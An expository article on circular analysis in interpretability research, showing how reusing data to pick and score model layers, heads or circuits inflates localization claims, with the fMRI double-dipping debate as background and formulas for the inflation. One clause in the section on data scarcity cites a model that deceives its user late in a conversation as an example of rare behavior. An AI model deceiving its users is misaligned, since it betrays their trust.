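# Circular inference when locating behaviors in a model's layers and components

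## Locating a behavior inside a model, and where circular reasoning enters

Interpretability is the study of how neural networks produce their outputs, and much of it involves finding where in a network something happens. A researcher may report that a language model represents whether a statement is true in its fourteenth layer, or that a handful of its parts determine which name comes next in a sentence. These are localization claims, meaning claims that a behavior or concept depends on, or is represented in, a specific part of a model. Developers use them to decide which part of a model to monitor or edit.

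A localization claim is inflated when the researcher uses the same data to choose a component and to measure how well it performs. The component that scores highest does so partly by chance, so its score on those data overstates how well it would perform on new data. Researchers usually call this circular analysis or double dipping, and those in brain imaging debated it at length from 2009 on.

### The parts of a transformer

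Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, which then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, or MLP, which works on each token separately. Both blocks add their output to the vector that came in. If x_l is the vector on entry to layer l, then, leaving out some rescaling steps, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of the field, write the update as

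x_(l+1) = x_l + attention(x_l) + feedforward(x_l + attention(x_l)).

Researchers call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer the model converts it into probabilities for the next token.

An attention block consists of several attention heads that work in parallel. Each head computes a weight for every earlier token and copies a weighted mix of information from those tokens to the current one. A feed-forward block contains thousands of neurons, each producing one number per token. All these intermediate numbers, called activations, change with the text, whereas the model's learned weights stay fixed after training. One neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers also train separate networks, called sparse autoencoders, that re-express the activations as a much larger set of learned features, few of them active at once.

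A claim can name any of these components or a connection between two of them, and there are many of both. GPT-2 small, an old OpenAI model that interpretability researchers still use as a standard test case, has 12 layers with 12 heads each. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, counts 32,491 connections in it. The models in Li and Subramani (2026), *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, have between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons and are still small by present standards.

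### Ways of finding a location

A probe is a small, often linear, classifier trained to predict a label from a model's activations. To look for truthfulness, a researcher might run a thousand true and false statements through the model, record the activations at layer 10, and train a probe to separate the two groups. If the probe also works on new statements, layer 10 contains the information in a form the probe can read. The probe can't show whether the model uses that information.

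Patching and ablation get at use by intervening. In patching, the researcher replaces a component's activation with one from a different run and watches the output. Zhang and colleagues describe a well-known example in which the experimenters scrambled the words "Space Needle" in a prompt, so that the model no longer answered "Seattle", and then restored single activations from an undisturbed run to see which of them brought the answer back. Ablation removes a component's contribution, usually by setting its activation to zero or to an average. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, treat all such work as a search for causal mediators, components that stand between input and output. They measure a component's importance by its indirect effect, which for a given input is

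indirect effect = m(component left as it was) − m(component altered),

where m is some measure of the output, such as the probability of the right answer.

Steering changes what a model does by adding a direction to its activations. A common method takes the average activation on prompts that bring out a behavior, subtracts the average on prompts that bring out its opposite, and adds the difference at some layer during a new run. Researchers disagree about how much evidence a successful edit gives about where the behavior is located.

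In circuit discovery, researchers look for a set of components and connections that together carry out a behavior. They score each connection by its effect on the behavior, or by a fast approximation of that effect, and prune the weak ones until a small subnetwork, the circuit, remains. The circuit's faithfulness is how closely it reproduces the full model's behavior with everything else switched off.

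### The usual procedure

Different as these methods are, researchers tend to use them in the same order:

1. Score every candidate location.
2. Keep the best one, or the best few.
3. Measure how well the kept location does.
4. Conclude that the behavior sits there.

Circuit work also fits the pattern. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) describes it as scoring each connection on each prompt, combining the scores across a set of prompts, and applying a selection rule to the combined scores.

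Steps 2 and 3 can share data, as in this invented example. Suppose a model has 12 layers, and a probe at any one of them would classify exactly 70% of all relevant statements correctly. A researcher trains a probe at each layer on one set of statements and tests all 12 probes on 100 others. The scores range from 63% to 77%, with layer 8 scoring highest. The researcher selects layer 8 and reports that a probe there detects truth with 77% accuracy.

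The probes never saw the 100 test statements in training, but the researcher used those statements both to choose layer 8 and to score it. On 100 fresh statements, the same probe would get about 70%, and some other layer would probably come first. Both the score and the location are wrong here. If layer 8 had truly been better than the rest, the researcher might have picked the right layer and still overstated how good it was.

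### Three statistical errors, and a problem of another kind

The error in the invented case, choosing a location and scoring it on the same data, also occurs in practice. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) examined networks that process brain-wave recordings, in 36 combinations of model, starting weights and dataset. Choosing the layer on separate validation data instead of the test data lowered the reported peak score by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the worst combination. In nine combinations, an intermediate layer chosen on the test data seemed to beat the model's final output, but the layer chosen on validation data did worse than that output. The inflation was smaller in *Character Information in Language Models* (2026), which probed twelve layers per model, and ranged from 0.001 to 0.019 depending on the task. The remedy is to take the final measurement on held-out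 data, meaning data not used for any earlier choice. *Hidden APIs in Language Models* (2026) fixed the layer on validation data before the test comparisons, explaining that a scan of all layers on the test set would have inflated its main score.

Searching many locations and reporting only one is a different fault, though the two often occur together. Suppose a researcher tests each of the 144 heads of GPT-2 small for a link with some label, at the customary 5% significance level. If no head is linked to the label, about seven will still pass by chance, and any one of them, reported alone, will look like a discovery. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) demonstrates the same problem with BERT, an older language model, after randomizing its weights so that it kept nothing from training. Over 300 sentences from film reviews, activations at various layers still showed statistically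 significant correlations with whether the review was favorable. A stricter threshold that accounts for every test removes findings like these.

Searching for the layer with the best score can mislead even when the result isn't due to chance. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) looked for an internal signal that a question lacks the information needed to answer it. It measured the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In one of its tests, every layer after the initial embedding scored between 0.885 and 0.934 in all four models. One of those layers must score highest, but naming it as the signal's location would tell readers almost nothing. Held-out data would not help, because they correct the chosen layer's score but don't show how the other layers scored. Readers therefore need the scores for all layers. *Hidden APIs* includes its full curve, which peaks at layer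 19 within a broad region from about layer 16 to 23, and so it claims a stage of processing rather than an exact layer.

Circular reasoning can also enter through the settings of the analysis. Anyone looking for a circuit must decide how to corrupt the prompts, what to put in place of a removed activation, which measure of the output to use and how large the circuit may be, and published work supports several options for each. Mahale ran 15,840 combinations of such choices on GPT-2 small for a single task, indirect object identification, in which the model should continue "Ann and Tom went out, and Tom handed the keys to" with "Ann". Of the 7,561 combinations that yielded a circuit, 47.9% placed the behavior mainly in early layers and 43.6% mainly in late ones. A researcher who tried a few settings and published only the result they preferred could have reported either. Psychologists encountered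 this problem earlier and called it undisclosed flexibility.

Mahale's figures cover only one model and one task. More than half the combinations produced no circuit, and one of the four output measures accounted for about half of those that did. Much of the disagreement also comes from comparing circuits of different sizes. With size held fixed, two analyses still disagreed about the layers 27% of the time, though random circuits of the same size disagreed more often. The circuits are therefore informative, but a reader can't trust the location they give without knowing the settings, and using fresh prompts doesn't solve that problem.

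A researcher can avoid all three errors and still be wrong about what the location does. Li and Subramani extracted circuits for six tasks in five models, using 1,000 prompts per task to find each circuit and 200 separate prompts to test it. For most tasks, ablating a circuit of heads and feed-forward blocks lowered accuracy more than ablating a random set of the same size and make-up, so the effect was real. But ablating the circuit for a different task did nearly as much damage. Ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by 0.7 percentage points more than ablating the other five did on average under one scoring method, and by 5.4 points more under another. The circuits consisted largely of the same feed-forward blocks, which the model apparently needs for almost anything, including both addition and multiple-choice science questions. A circuit found this way for addition therefore can't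 be described as specific to addition.

Circuits made of single neurons did better on this count, with gaps of 29.4 and 26.8 points, but the neurons that recurred from prompt to prompt made up only about 4% of a typical prompt's circuit. More data alone cannot show that a component is specific to one behavior. That requires a comparison with other behaviors, which is uncommon. Mueller and colleagues' criteria for a good explanation include selectivity, which means that the explanation covers the phenomenon of interest and little else. They observe that researchers seldom measure it.

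### What is random in a deterministic network

An obvious objection to importing any of this from brain science is that networks can be measured without noise. A brain scanner is noisy and captures only a blurred part of what the brain is doing, but a trained network gives the same activations every time it processes the same text, and the researcher can read all of them. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) lists this among the advantages of working on artificial networks: "There's no recording noise." Without noise, it may seem that luck could not have affected which layer scored highest.

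The objection holds for a single prompt. Patching one head on one prompt gives an exact, repeatable effect. But localization claims are hardly ever about one prompt, or even about the particular hundred that the researcher used. They concern true statements in general, or all sentences of a certain form, and the prompts are a sample from that population. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) treats the questions in tests of what models can do the same way, as draws from a population that nobody sees in full. In the invented case, the standard deviation of a layer's score over repeated draws of 100 statements is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or about 4.6 percentage points, all of it due to which statements were drawn.

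Méloux and colleagues measured this kind of variation for causal effects. They define a connection's importance as its average effect over the whole population of prompts, each paired with its corrupted counterpart, so any finite set of prompts gives only an estimate. They then computed each connection's effect in GPT-2 small exactly for each prompt, so approximation added no error. The standard deviation across prompts was often close to half the mean. With the quick approximations that most circuit studies rely on, it often exceeded the mean.

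Whether the model itself counts as a sample depends on the claim. Monitoring one deployed model requires knowing only about that model. But a claim that "language models" do something in their middle layers generalizes over training runs, which each start from random weights and see their data in a random order. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) compared ten runs of Pythia-160m, a small open model with 144 heads, that differed only in the random seed. All ten were between 91% and 99% accurate at indirect object identification. In one run a single head carried the answer on 99.4% of prompts, while in another the best single head did so on only 23.6%. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) found that heads that attend to the preceding token emerged at similar points in training across seeds, but in different places in the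 model.

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that most circuit studies examine one model, often at one moment of its training. They add that anyone who compares seeds has already decided to treat the peculiarities of a single run as noise. That decision affects what the claim is meant to cover, so a researcher should make it before choosing the data.

Interpretability researchers can get new data much more easily than brain scientists can. More brain data requires more hours of scanning, and the volunteer may no longer be available. A network can process millions more prompts without its neurons changing, and for many standard tasks a program can generate another thousand prompts from a template in seconds. When labeled examples are scarcer, a researcher can still choose a layer without using the final test data. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours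 in Large Language Models* (2026) did this by comparing all 32 layers of its model with cross-validation within the training data, repeatedly fitting on one part and scoring on another. Separate data are hard to get mainly when each example needs a person's judgment or when the behavior is rare, as with a model that deceives its user only late in a long conversation.

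## The dispute over double dipping in brain imaging

Brain scientists have less data to spare, and in 2009 two papers reported that many of them were using the same scans to choose locations and to measure them. The resulting argument lasted about a year and covered several questions that interpretability researchers now face, such as whether a strict significance test makes double dipping harmless.

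### Voxels, contrasts and regions of interest

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen levels, an indirect sign of how active nearby neurons are. The scanner divides the brain into voxels, blocks of 1 to 125 cubic millimeters, and measures each one every two or three seconds. A single image contains 40,000 to 500,000 voxels, according to *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition* (Vul, Harris and colleagues, 2009), one of the two papers that started the dispute.

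Any task engages most of the brain, if only because people must see the screen and press a button. Researchers therefore work with contrasts, which are differences between a voxel's response in one condition and its response in another, such as reading words and looking at meaningless patterns. They often choose a region of interest, a set of voxels to average and study more closely. They can define the region by anatomy, for example by taking every voxel in the amygdala, or by response, by taking every voxel that passes some threshold on a contrast. Researchers had already argued over whether to define regions by response at all, but the 2009 dispute was about measuring a region on the same scans that had been used to define it.

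Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, counted how often this happened in all 134 fMRI papers that *Nature*, *Science*, *Nature Neuroscience*, *Neuron* and the *Journal of Neuroscience* published in 2008. Of these, 57 (42%) contained at least one analysis of selected data whose result was not independent of the selection. Another 20 described their methods too vaguely to judge. Kriegeskorte and colleagues did not conclude that the 57 papers were wrong, because a paper's main claim might not depend on the circular analysis and they could not tell how large the distortions were. To show how large such distortions could be, they ran common analyses on data they knew contained no effect.

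### Decoding a task from random numbers

They began with a real experiment in which volunteers in a scanner looked at pictures of objects from different categories and judged either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. The experiment tested whether activity in the inferior temporal cortex, an area involved in recognizing objects, reflected the object's category and the volunteer's task.

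Kriegeskorte and colleagues used all the scanner runs to select every voxel in the area that distinguished any two conditions at p < 0.001, before dividing the data. They then averaged the response pattern for each condition over the odd-numbered runs, and gave each pattern from the even-numbered runs the label of the odd-run pattern it resembled more. This classifier was right more than 90% of the time for both category and task, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

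When they replaced the scans with random numbers, they obtained equivalent results.

The even runs were left out of the classifier's training but were used to select the voxels. Among many voxels of noise, some will by chance respond more strongly to the same condition in both the odd and the even runs, and selecting on all the runs picks out those voxels. When Kriegeskorte and colleagues selected voxels without the test data, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. In the real scans, task decoding also fell to chance, while category decoding dropped to about 75% and remained significant. So double dipping had exaggerated a real category effect and apparently produced all of the task effect.

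An interpretability researcher can easily make this mistake while believing the data are properly split. Suppose someone uses all the statements in a dataset to pick the 100 neurons that best separate true statements from false ones, then trains a probe on those neurons with half the statements and tests it on the other half. The probe's measured accuracy will be too high, for the same reason as the classifier's.

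Kriegeskorte and colleagues expect circular selection to distort results more when there are more locations to choose from and more noise in each. They also expect more distortion from selecting scattered voxels than from selecting one solid block, because a scattered set can fit the noise more closely. By that reasoning, picking one layer out of twelve should usually inflate a score much less than picking 100 neurons out of many thousands.

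### A real region with a false difference

The random numbers contained no real effect, and one could object that a strict threshold would have prevented the false result. Kriegeskorte and colleagues therefore simulated a case with a real region and a strict threshold. The simulated brain had 30 × 30 × 20 voxels, with an active block of 100 voxels in the middle. The block responded equally to conditions A and B, and did not respond to C or D. They added noise and located the active region with the contrast A − D, using a threshold that kept the chance of any false cluster in the whole volume below 5%.

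The search marked a region that largely coincided with the true one. They then averaged the responses inside that region, using the same data, and tested whether it responded more to A than to B. The true difference was zero, so a valid test should have found a significant difference in about 5 of 100 simulations at p < 0.05 and in 1 of 100 at p < 0.01. Their test found one in 20 of 100 and 9 of 100, respectively.

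The error came from voxels at the edges of the region. Noise that raised a border voxel's response to A also raised A − D, which made the voxel more likely to be included. Noise in its response to B did not affect inclusion. The region's average response to A was therefore too high. When Kriegeskorte and colleagues defined the region on separate data, the false difference between A and B disappeared. Correcting for multiple tests had guarded against a false positive in the claim that something in that place responds more to A than to D, but not against bias in further measurements of the same place.

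### Contrasts that look independent

If choosing voxels by A − D biases a test of A − B, an obvious remedy is to choose them by a quantity unrelated to the test. Many researchers selected voxels by their total response, A + B, and then tested the difference, A − B. The weights for the sum and the difference, (1, 1) and (1, −1), are orthogonal, meaning that the products of their corresponding weights sum to zero. Researchers often took this as proof that the selection could not bias the test.

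It is not a proof, because the two estimates may differ in how noisy they are. If a researcher estimates A from n_A measurements and B from n_B, each with independent noise of variance σ², then

covariance of (A + B) and (A − B) = σ²/n_A − σ²/n_B.

This is zero only when n_A equals n_B. When there is more data for A than for B, the estimate of B is noisier, so selecting voxels with a high total favors those in which noise has raised B. The estimated difference A − B is then too low.

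The general condition depends on the design matrix X, which records when each condition occurred. For selection weights c and test weights d, ordinary least-squares estimates are independent when cᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹d = 0, provided the noise at one moment is unrelated to the noise at the next. fMRI noise carries over from one image to the next, so a small bias may remain even when the equation holds. Kriegeskorte and colleagues give the example of a researcher who shows faces for as long as places and objects combined, picks the voxels that respond to pictures in general, and compares faces with the average of the other two. The weights are orthogonal, but the equation doesn't hold, and the selected voxels will seem to respond less to faces than they do. A set of prompts with twice as many true statements as false ones would create the same problem for anyone who picked neurons by their overall activity.

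### The proposed policy

Their supplement turns all this into a procedure, in order of preference:

1. Analyze every location and correct for the number of tests. If that answers the question, there is no selection to worry about.
2. If the question requires a selected region, show that the selection cannot affect the result, as when anatomy alone defines the region. Then use all the data.
3. Without such a demonstration, select on one part of the data and measure on another. In cross-validation, repeat the selection for every split.
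4. If none of this is possible, model the effect of the selection by simulation, or publish the result with a visible mark that it is circular.

The split in step 3 has to keep the noise in the two halves independent. Kriegeskorte and colleagues recommend dividing fMRI data by whole runs, since putting alternate images into different halves would leave related noise in both. They also advise researchers to run the entire analysis on random data. An effect in random data reveals an error, but finding no effect does not prove that the analysis is sound.

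They anticipated the complaint that splitting the data makes real effects harder to detect. They answered that a researcher who wants more sensitivity can openly relax the significance threshold to 0.1 or 0.2. Readers then know how often the test gives a false alarm, which nobody knows for a circular test.

### Voodoo correlations

The paper by Vul and colleagues was more pointed because it listed the studies it criticized. It circulated online as "Voodoo Correlations in Social Neuroscience" before it appeared under a milder title. It covered studies in which researchers scan a group of people, score each person on some trait or feeling, and look for brain areas whose activity correlates with the score. In one, 13 people experienced social rejection during a game, and the distress they reported correlated at .88 with activity in the anterior cingulate cortex. Another reported a correlation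 of .96 between proneness to anxiety and the response of a small brain area to angry speech.

Vul and colleagues thought these numbers were too high to be true. Two noisy measurements cannot be expected to correlate perfectly even if the things they measure do. The usual formula is

expected correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one × reliability of the other),

where reliability is how closely a measurement agrees with itself when repeated. They put the reliability of personality questionnaires at about .8 at best, and that of single voxels at about .7. A perfect relationship would then show up as a correlation of about .75 (they print .74), and the literature contained many that were higher.

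Vul and colleagues already suspected a cause of the high correlations. Vul and Pashler (2012) recall that other researchers had taken an analysis that seemed to reveal stable preferences in brain tissue, applied it to voxels from the nasal cavity, and found a similar variety of preferences there. To check whether a similar problem explained the high correlations, Vul and colleagues collected 55 papers with 274 significant correlations and asked the researchers how they had computed them. They received replies for 53 papers. In 28 of these, the researchers had correlated the trait with every voxel separately, kept the voxels where the correlation was high enough, and reported the correlation in those voxels from the same data.

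Vul and colleagues tested this procedure on simulated noise. Each simulated experiment had 10 people, with random, unrelated values for 10,000 voxels and one trait. The researchers kept the voxels that correlated positively with the trait at p < .01, and found that the average activity of those voxels correlated very highly with the trait. This was almost inevitable, because with 10 people a correlation has to exceed .7 to pass that threshold.

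Their most instructive case is a study of jealousy, because it seemed to contain its own control. Activity in the insula correlated with jealousy at .88 in men but −.03 in women, while in part of the temporal lobe the correlation was .88 in women and −.07 in men. The researchers had picked the insula location for its correlation in men and the temporal one for its correlation in women. This selection inflated only one of the two correlations in each area, so random data could also have made men and women appear to use different areas. An interpretability researcher would risk the same error by picking one head for its effect on addition and another for its effect on translation, then using the same prompts to report that each head matters for only one task.

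As a remedy, Vul and colleagues proposed choosing the region without looking at the trait scores, or using half of the scanner runs to choose it and the other half to measure the correlation. Most of the raw data still existed, so they urged the researchers they had criticized to reanalyze it and publish corrections.

### What the critics disputed

No one denied the basic mechanism. The critics disagreed about whether it had damaged the conclusions of the papers concerned, and by how much.

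Lieberman, Berkman and Wager (2009) defended the studies most firmly, in *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo*. Lieberman had also co-authored the social rejection study. They argued that the studies had drawn their conclusions in a single valid step, by testing every voxel against the trait, and that the correlation reported afterward only described the result of that test. Nichols and Poline (2009) made a similar case in *Commentary on Vul et al.'s (2009) "Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies"*. They argued that a properly corrected threshold leaves at most a 5% chance that the map contains even one false positive, so the simulation on pure noise misrepresents studies that used one. In their view, Vul and colleagues had confused finding where an effect is with estimating how large it is.

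This is a good defense of claims about location, but it works less well for what some of the researchers wrote. In *Reply to comments on "Puzzlingly high correlations in fMRI studies of emotion"* (2009), Vul, Harris and colleagues, the original critics, went back to the papers and found the correlations used as measures of strength. A 2005 paper co-written by Lieberman compared how well brain activity and a questionnaire predicted people's accuracy in sensing their own bodies. Brain activity accounted for 74% of the variation and the questionnaire for only 16%, and the paper concluded that brain activity was the much better predictor. The comparison was unfair because the brain figure came from selected voxels, while the questionnaire figure involved no such selection. Another researcher had described such correlations to a university press office as "insanely strong".

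In their reply, Vul and colleagues also questioned the value of reporting only where a correlation occurs. They suspected that few correlations between brain and behavior are exactly zero. If so, readers learn little from a map of nonzero correlations unless it also gives their size. This applies even more to language models, where a researcher can run enough prompts to make almost any nonzero effect statistically significant.

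Lieberman, Berkman and Wager estimated the inflation by comparing the circular and independent correlations that Vul and colleagues had collected. They put it at about .12, which they called modest. But this comparison can't measure the inflation, because the two sets of correlations came from different studies of different traits. The independent correlations were probably too high as well, since journals tend to publish only significant results. Vul and colleagues saw no way to find the inflation in a given study except to reanalyze its data.

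When they wrote their reply, they knew of one such reanalysis, by Poldrack and Mumford (2009) in *Independence in ROI analysis*, and its results partly supported both sides. Poldrack and Mumford found correlations above .8 even in a region chosen independently of the data, and concluded that Vul and colleagues were wrong to call such values implausible. But the reply reports that in the same work a circular correlation of about .81 fell to about .56 under cross-validation, which cut the variation explained from 66% to 31%. One data set does not establish a typical figure, but it shows that the bias can be much larger than .12.

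Nichols and Poline also disputed the ceiling of .74. The formula limits the correlation in the whole population, and a small sample can exceed it by chance. They gave the example of 25 people, with a margin of error of about ±.4, which would make an observed .9 compatible with a true .7. They conceded that a more exact interval might be narrower. By Fisher's standard formula, most samples of 25 from a population with a correlation of .7 will have correlations between .42 and .86, so .9 would be unusual. With 12 people, the range extends to .91, and 12 was the average sample size in the surveyed studies that had reported correlations of .8, according to the reply. The critics were right that one such correlation doesn't prove an error, but chance of that kind should produce low values as well as high ones.

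Yarkoni (2009), in *Big Correlations in Little Studies*, agreed that the correlations were grossly inflated but attributed this mostly to small samples combined with strict thresholds. In a small study, only a very large correlation can pass a strict threshold, so whatever passes is probably an overestimate. Vul and colleagues checked their own collection and found that larger studies had reported smaller correlations, whether or not the analysis was circular. The two explanations are largely compatible, because selection causes the inflation in both and a small sample makes it worse. But Yarkoni's explanation implies that a stricter threshold, while reducing the number of false discoveries, makes the remaining ones more exaggerated.

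### The dead salmon

People often mention another 2009 study alongside double dipping, although it illustrates a different error. Bennett and colleagues put a dead Atlantic salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and analyzed the scans as they would a human volunteer's. A few voxels in the fish appeared to respond to the photographs at a threshold that was not adjusted for the number of voxels tested, but none did after they corrected for it. The 2025 experiment on a BERT model with randomized weights takes its title from this fish.

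The salmon analysis went wrong in the search, before anyone measured a selected region. Kriegeskorte and colleagues note that many studies of the time used an uncorrected threshold of p < .001. With 100,000 voxels, a typical number by their account, about 100 would pass by chance. Correcting for the number of tests would have removed the salmon's response. It would not have prevented the false difference between A and B in the simulated region, because that search was already properly corrected.

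The two errors can also occur together. Vul and colleagues examined the social rejection study's rule for counting a result as real, which required at least 10 adjacent voxels, each with p < .005. The study put the chance of a false positive at less than one in a million per voxel. But when Vul and colleagues simulated pure noise with the same scanner settings, nearly every simulation produced a cluster that satisfied the rule. Keeping the false-positive rate below the usual 5% would have required 41 adjacent voxels. They suspected that the researchers had taken their figure from a table meant for a single flat slice of the brain. A correlation measured in a region found this way could be entirely noise, and the study's use of a recognized correction would not alert the reader. Vul and colleagues stressed, however, that most of the papers they surveyed did not contain this mistake.

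### What the two sides agreed on

About a year into the dispute, five of the participants answered the same 14 questions side by side in Kriegeskorte, Lindquist and colleagues (2010), *Everything you never wanted to know about circular analysis*. The five included Vul, Nichols and Poldrack, but not Lieberman, so both critics of common practice and people who had criticized those critics took part. They agreed that a circular estimate is not a useful measure of effect size and that nobody should base a statistical inference on one. They also agreed that slight distortions were common in the literature and that severe errors were less common.

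They still disagreed about whether to print circular estimates at all. Kriegeskorte and Vul opposed it. Nichols would allow the estimates if they were clearly labeled, and considered plots of the selected data essential for checking that one or two unusual people had not produced the result. In the supplement to the earlier paper, Kriegeskorte and colleagues had warned that selection can hide outliers as well as reveal them, because it also favors voxels in which noise has moved everyone else closer to the line.

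Nichols also thought that circularity rarely caused false discoveries, and that neglect of multiple testing was doing far more harm. Nichols wrote that time and budgets were too limited to scan one group of people to find an effect and a second group to measure it, so researchers would have to choose between finding an effect and measuring it. The other four saw more value in splitting the data.

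The five also had to settle what makes two data sets independent. If a researcher selects a region in certain people and measures it in other scans of the same people, only the noise is new. They agreed that this is enough for claims about the people studied, including claims about a region located separately in each of them, but that a claim about the population requires new people. The same distinction applies to claims about one trained network and claims about networks in general.

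### Practice since then

Some later studies follow the advice closely. *Context-dependent abstraction of temporal relationships during naturalistic episodic memory* scanned 17 people and defined each person's region of interest from the other 16 people's data, so no one was measured in a region they had helped to choose. *Regime shift detection and neurocomputational substrates for under and overreactions to change* used the same method for some of its regions and took others from an anatomical atlas and an earlier meta-analysis. *Brain networks underlying the processing of sound symbolism related to softness perception* located its regions with data from a previous study by the same team, and gives avoiding "double-dipping" as the reason.

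These examples show that the precautions are feasible and that some researchers now routinely explain them to readers. They do not show how common double dipping still is, because researchers who take these precautions are also the most likely to describe them. Measuring that would require a new count like the one for 2008.

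## Calculating how far selection inflates a score

A researcher can estimate how much selection will inflate a probe's accuracy score before running anything, because the noise in that score depends mainly on the number of test prompts. Brain scientists could measure the inflation in a given study only by reanalyzing its data.

### Why the best score is too high

Write the observed score of candidate i as

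X_i = μ_i + ε_i,

where μ_i is its true score, meaning its score over the whole population of prompts, and ε_i is the error that comes from testing on a sample. The errors average zero, so any single score, taken alone, is a fair estimate. Now let b be the candidate with the highest true score. The highest observed score is never lower than X_b, and it is higher whenever another candidate gets lucky enough to win. Averaged over many possible test sets, therefore,

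E[max X_i] ≥ E[X_b] = μ_b.

On average, the winning score overstates even the best candidate's true score, unless that candidate wins every time. If another candidate wins, the gap between the winning score and the winner's own true score is larger. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026), a study of companies that test several versions of something and adopt the best performer, separates these two gaps. Suppose layer A has a true accuracy of 0.72 and layer B 0.70, but B wins with an observed 0.76. That score is 0.04 above A's true accuracy and 0.06 above B's. The 0.02 difference is the regret, the accuracy lost by picking the wrong layer.

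Someone who only wants a usable layer may not mind an inflated score. If all layers are equally good, picking any of them loses nothing, and the only harm is that the layer will perform worse than its score indicated. This matters more for a localization claim, because the choice of layer is itself the finding.

### The largest of many errors

When all candidates are equally good, the inflation is just the expected size of the largest error. For m independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation s, the usual approximation is

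expected largest error ≈ s√(2 ln m).

The expression is really an upper limit, and *Representative Action Selection for Large Action Space Bandit Families* (2025) gives a short proof. For any positive number d, exp(d × largest error) is one of the m terms exp(d × ε_i), so it cannot exceed their sum. Each term averages exp(d²s²/2). Because the exponential curve bends upward, exp(d × expected largest error) is at most the average of exp(d × largest error), and so at most m × exp(d²s²/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by d gives

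expected largest error ≤ (ln m)/d + ds²/2.

The right-hand side is smallest at d = √(2 ln m)/s, where it equals s√(2 ln m). The proof does not require the layers' errors to be independent, so the limit also holds when they are related.

As an estimate it is too high for the numbers that matter here. DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov (2014), in *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions*, urge people to stop using it unless m is "fantastically large". For 50 candidates it gives 2.80 standard deviations, when the true figure is 2.25, and even for a billion it gives 6.44 instead of 6.09. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, offer a better formula for anything from two candidates to 100 million:

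expected largest error ≈ s × (0.2069 ln(ln m) + 0.942)⁴.

For up to 200 candidates, one can also look up the exact values in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*.

### A search through 32 layers with nothing to find

In a hypothetical experiment, a researcher trains a probe at each of a model's 32 layers to sort prompts into two classes, then tests all 32 probes on the same 200 prompts, half from each class. No layer contains any information about the classes, so every probe has a true accuracy of 0.50.

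The standard error of one probe's accuracy is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200), or 0.035. The largest of 32 independent errors averages 2.07 standard errors, so the best layer should score about 0.57. A companion formula from Balakrishnan and colleagues gives that best score a standard deviation of only about 0.017. Someone who ignored the other 31 layers would see a result two standard errors above chance. If each layer has a 5% chance of passing an uncorrected significance test, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95³², or 81%.

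Here is the expected best score for searches of different sizes, when every candidate is guessing and their errors are independent:

| Candidates | Largest error, in standard errors | By √(2 ln m) | Best score, 200 prompts | Best score, 2,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.63 | 2.23 | 0.558 | 0.518 |
| 32 | 2.07 | 2.63 | 0.573 | 0.523 |
| 144 | 2.64 | 3.15 | 0.593 | 0.529 |
| 1,024 | 3.25 | 3.72 | 0.615 | 0.536 |

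The last row would apply if the researcher searched individual attention heads, with 32 in each layer. Searching 32 times as many candidates raises the expected inflation by just over half, from 0.073 to 0.115. Using ten times as many prompts divides the inflation by √10, or about 3.2. To keep the expected inflation below 0.01, the researcher would need about 10,700 test prompts to search layers and about 26,400 to search heads.

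Researchers keep widening their searches. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat and Gnassounou (2026) ran more than 144,000 probe evaluations on vision and language models, comparing several places within each layer as well as different layers. Choosing the best layer and place together improved on the final layer by much more than choosing the best layer with the place fixed. A wider search produces some improvement even in noise. If each of the 32 layers in the invented experiment offered eight places to probe, the expected best score would rise from 0.573 to 0.600. But chance is unlikely to explain the whole result, because the same combination often did best for the vision models, and another often did best for the language models.

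### A real signal in no particular layer

If every layer in the invented experiment instead had a true accuracy of 0.70, as in the earlier example with 12 layers, the standard error would be √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200), or 0.032, and the best layer should score about 0.77. Every layer would pass any reasonable test against guessing, and correctly, because every layer is better than guessing. But which layer came first would be luck, with each having one chance in 32. With 2,000 prompts the best layer would score only about 0.72, but its position would still be a matter of luck.

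Testing the winning layer against 0.50 can't detect this problem, because the test doesn't measure the other layers. Brain scientists call this mistake the imager's fallacy. *An Antidote to the Imager's Fallacy* (de Hollander, Wagenmakers and colleagues, 2014) describes how researchers see a significant result in region A and none in region B, then conclude that A is selectively involved. That conclusion requires a test of the difference between A and B, as *Guidelines for reporting an fMRI study* also states. People easily make this mistake when reading a map. *Confidence Intervals for fMRI Activation Maps* reports an experiment in which 35 undergraduates looked at a brain map and were asked whether one marked location was significantly more active than another. The map alone didn't provide enough information to tell, but 83% said yes.

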